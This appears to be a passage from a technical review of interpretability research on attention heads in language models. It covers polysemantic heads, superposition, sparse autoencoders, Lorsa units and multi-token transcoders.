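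A head's label can also become inaccurate as training continues. After 8,500 training steps, the third head mainly helped complete words such as "transient" and "Fitzgerald". By step 50,000, none of these words were among the tokens it affected most.

The learning coefficient in the paper's title gives a separate check on the labels. To estimate it for one head, Wang and colleagues sampled weights $w$ close to the head's trained weights $w^*$ and measured how much the loss $\ell$ rose on average:

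$$\hat\lambda = c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\big),$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant. The estimate is high if small changes to the weights do a lot of damage, which suggests that the head stores a lot of information. Heads with the same label had similar curves over training, and in the second layer, heads that had memorised more word sequences scored higher. The labels therefore group heads in a sensible way, but they still hide differences. The two induction heads finished with almost the same coefficient, yet one had a clearly higher coefficient on program code. Ablating that one mostly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

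### Years, split words and line breaks

Luger and colleagues found a clearer case of a head with several functions in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had called it a line width head because it helps calculate how many characters the current line contains, using information from character-counting heads in the layer before. When they used HeadVis to examine the head on ordinary text, they found two other functions.

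| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A line break | The previous line break |
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

Few of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at fell outside these three groups. But tokens that look different to us can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the three behaviours might have come from a single computation. To check this, they collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of positions where it writes most, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers had already assigned each pair to a behaviour using simple rules about the tokens, so the clusters could not have influenced the grouping.

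The head's weights give some evidence that it handles years and split words differently, even though in both cases a later piece of something the tokeniser has split attends to the first piece. Luger and colleagues calculated which features interact most strongly with a year feature in the QK circuit, and all of them were about years. If the head had a general rule for joining pieces, we might expect some features for word fragments among them. The clusters don't settle the question, because digits and letters could form separate clusters even if the head treated them by the same rule.

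A stricter test would be to find weights for three new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues suggest this test but have not carried it out.

The head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. An attribution for 1776 pairs a "current token is 1" feature with a feature for the three-digit ending. This explains the score for 1776 but not why the head stops at 1986, which is still unclear.

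### A head that fetches whatever is relevant

Earlier work identified the answer selection head, in the middle layers of the same model, for its role in multiple-choice questions. On these questions, a feature at the query position for being about to give an answer matches a "correct answer" feature at the key position, and the OV circuit copies that answer's label. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, where the head's attention patterns give only a vague idea of its function. Principal component analysis doesn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each form one continuous cloud.

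Luger and colleagues compared QK attributions for a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each text, the key feature marked some content as relevant, the query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the OV circuit copied the content the head attended to. But the features differed between texts, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurred together with the sentiment key feature. The head could have one general function, or many separate ones that follow the same template.

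To decide between these, they multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix $W_K$ and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. These features are nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, so the key matrix brings them together. As a toy example, if $W_K$ added up the two entries of a vector, the perpendicular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would both become 1, and every query would give them the same attention score. Luger and colleagues found the same kind of merging on the query side.

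If the head responds to different kinds of relevant content in the same way, it makes sense to say it has one function. That is their best guess, but they have no precise description to test and analysed only a handful of examples. The projection test can also produce matches by chance. They drew their features from a set of 10 million, so some will land near any given feature in the much smaller key space, and "relevant content" is a broad enough theme to fit many of them. Repeating the test with a random key matrix, and judging the results blind, would show how often this happens.

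*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found "general-purpose" heads in translation models. These heads are useful for several relations between words, across different languages and grammatical phenomena. The paper suggests that such a head's outputs share a component across these uses. If so, the head may have a single function that is useful for several tasks.

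### Several functions without superposition

A component is polysemantic if it has several unrelated functions. Superposition means that several components share a function while each also serves others. In an MLP, polysemantic neurons imply superposition because a neuron's output is always its activation multiplied by one fixed vector $w$. For example, if a neuron with $w=(1,1)$ responds to both academic citations and Korean text, an activation of 2 produces the output $(2,2)$ in either case, so later layers need information from other neurons to tell which is present.

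A head can write in more than one direction, as Luger and colleagues point out. Its output depends on the content of the attended position and can point in as many independent directions as a value vector has entries, often 64 or 128. For example, the line width head might write $(3,0)$ for a year and $(0,2)$ for a line break (invented numbers). A later component that reads only the first entry would then respond to years and ignore line breaks, without help from any other head. A head can therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition, and Luger and colleagues have not determined which is true of the line width head.

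Whether a head has one function or several matters for ablation. Kadem and Zheng note that removing a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions at once, so the result shows that the head is important but not what it does. If each function has its own output direction, a researcher can remove one direction and leave the others, though this removes only part of the function if several heads share it. Kadem and Zheng believe that heads in larger models have more functions, while Hayes and colleagues suspect that they have narrower ones.

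### Functions that need many dimensions

Even a head with a single function can be hard to describe. We can write its attention score, leaving out scaling, as a sum of products,

$$x_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_i=\sum_{r=1}^{R}(p_r\cdot x_t)(k_r\cdot x_i),$$

where the smallest possible $R$ is the rank of $W_{QK}$. With a rank of 1, a description needs only two directions, one for what the head looks from and one for what it looks for. With a rank of 128, it needs 256 directions. There are also infinitely many ways to split the same matrix into 128 products, so a single product may not correspond to anything meaningful.

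A head with a high rank can still be easy to describe. A literal induction head needs many dimensions to tell thousands of tokens apart, but "find the same token" covers them all because the relation never changes. Nobody has found an equally precise relation for the answer selection head. Luger and colleagues think that most attention functions might need only two to six dimensions, and researchers have interpreted spaces that small before, but that some functions might need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

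A singular value decomposition splits the matrix in one particular way. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that the resulting directions correspond to features. In a toy model, a few terms accounted for the attention score only when the relevant features were present. In Pythia, the scores generally depended on fewer terms as training went on. The Pythia heads came from a circuit that earlier work had identified, so the result may not apply to heads whose function is unknown.

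### Features in the output of an attention layer

If heads are the wrong unit, the simplest way to look for a better one is to train a sparse autoencoder on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer. Each feature then has a vector with one block of entries per head, and the norm of a block indicates how strongly that head writes the feature.

In 2024, a group of researchers used this method to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, they read the ten features with the longest blocks. In 14 heads, all ten features were related. One of these was L1H5, which attends from "cat" to "dog". In eight more heads, all but one or two were related, and four heads had exactly two themes. The researchers concluded that more than 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They also tested a head in layer 10 whose features suggested that it both copies numbers and completes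 web addresses. Setting its output to zero raised the loss on both tasks clearly more than doing the same to other heads in the layer.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as related. All ten features of one head in layer 5 responded to texts about particular subjects, but some of those subjects were unrelated to each other. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic, although they noted that it could have one general function, keeping track of context. The answer selection head raises the same problem. Ten features are also a small sample, so a head with ten related features may still have other functions.

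An autoencoder can also split one function into many features. In a two-layer model, researchers found 450 features that mostly came from one head and behaved like induction. One of them predicted "board" when "board" had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Luger and colleagues explain that this splitting happens because each feature can write only one direction, while copying needs different directions for different tokens.

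Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progress on Attention* that these autoencoders cannot explain why a head attends to one position and not another. They also note that the features are active only at the query position and that different heads may produce the same feature in different prompts.

### Thousands of narrow heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention layer instead. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and only the 64 most active units contribute at any position. Each unit reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

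$$z_t=\sum_{i\le t}A_{t,i}\,(w_v\cdot x_i),\qquad \text{output}_t=z_t\,w_o .$$

Since $z_t$ is a sum over earlier positions, it shows which tokens made the unit active. He et al. motivate the method partly by saying that the GPT-2 survey failed to interpret more than 90% of heads. The survey actually gave that figure for heads with more than one function, and this is a better reason to look for smaller units.

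Lorsa found units that resemble known heads, including attention sinks and heads that predict the next number in a series. It also found units for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. For "36+62=", one unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other units identify 62 in a similar way. None of the six units identifies either number by itself, so a researcher who tested one alone might give it a misleading label.

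Other units in the same model attend to words about one subject, such as the presidency, from every later token in the sentence. These units keep the topic available and make suitable words more likely, as He and colleagues suggest. They are closer to topic heads than anything Teimouri and colleagues found, but their proposed function is only a hypothesis, and a list of keywords might be enough to predict where they attend.

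To measure how easy the units are to interpret, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each one from examples and then predict its behaviour on other texts. The units are about as easy to interpret as features from sparse autoencoders. In 24 comparisons between the two, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

In the appendix, about half of the units needed only one of Pythia's original heads to account for 90% of their output, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. This implies that about half the units draw on more than one head, but the main text gives the share as about 25%, which would fit if it counted only units that need at least three. These shares also depend on the 90% cut-off, because a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as drawing on more than one.

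Like the autoencoders, Lorsa splits copying into many parts, with separate induction units for surnames, abbreviations and Italian text. It doesn't simplify how heads choose where to attend. Performance fell sharply when the units had fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads, so He and colleagues kept all the dimensions and made each group of 64 units in Pythia share a QK circuit. They acknowledge that this makes it doubtful whether each unit can be understood independently. In one comparison of training set-ups, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Its errors correlated with those of an autoencoder on the same layer, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same structure. Most of Lorsa's units were also inactive.

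### Mixing the patterns of several heads

A multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn and colleagues developed at Anthropic, keeps the original attention patterns but lets each feature combine them. An encoder first calculates how active feature $f$ is at every position. The feature then moves to later positions according to its own pattern,

$$A^{(f)}_{t,i}=\sum_h c_{f,h}\,a^{(h)}_{t,i},$$

where $a^{(h)}$ is the pattern of head $h$ and the weights $c_{f,h}$ are learned. If two heads give a position weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and $c$ is 0.5 for both, the feature gives it 0.6. The weights can also be negative, and some features subtract the previous token from the current one, for reasons that are still unclear. Finally, a decoder turns the features at each position into a prediction of the layer's output.

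Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another carries positive or negative sentiment and changes sign when the text reverses that sentiment. Induction features rely mainly on known induction heads, often in nearly identical mixtures.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the accuracy of the version whose features could combine heads, and it more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They treat this as moderate evidence that attention functions extend over several heads. However, features that can combine patterns should fit better even if the model has no functions shared between heads. They ask readers to treat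 all their results as preliminary.

They also report that functions may extend over several layers. An autoencoder trained on the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. But it would also need fewer if the two layers independently did some of the same work.

Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are examined together, which a better average fit doesn't provide.

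The transcoders also split functions that need many output dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues tried to identify these functions by grouping features with similar mixtures of heads. They expected many small groups for skip-grams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. If this reflects the model and not just the method, there may be no natural number of dimensions for a unit of attention.

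The transcoder copies its attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain how they arise. In a multiple-choice question, for example, this leaves the important step unexplained, which is selecting the answer to attend to. In separate experiments, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. Nearly all of their success came from about a thousand induction features, and adding more features hardly helped. They suspect that pairs of single directions may not be enough, which is consistent with He and colleagues' difficulty in reducing the query and key dimensions.

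### Two behaviours that share the same heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the QK circuit into single directions in a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It breaks each layer's query and key matrices into pieces that can span all of the layer's heads. Any query piece can interact with any key piece, whereas Jermyn and colleagues allowed each query feature only one partner. This may be one reason the approach gets further than theirs.

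Head 1 in layer 1 would normally count as the model's previous-token head, but it gives the previous token only about 60% of its attention. Much of that attention comes from one query piece and one key piece, both active at nearly every position. In several heads, the two interact most strongly over short distances. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating other query pieces made no visible difference.

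The same query piece also interacts with a second key piece, which is active on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, again in most of the layer's heads. Head 1 therefore takes part in at least two behaviours and shares both with other heads. It might still not be the example Luger and colleagues are looking for, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognise in a single head.

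Smaller pieces do not always have a clear function either. One pair in the same layer links forms of "to be" and similar verbs to an earlier "it", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is unusual". But the pair often also links the verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. The paper leaves open whether a larger model, or a later layer, would make these links more precisely.
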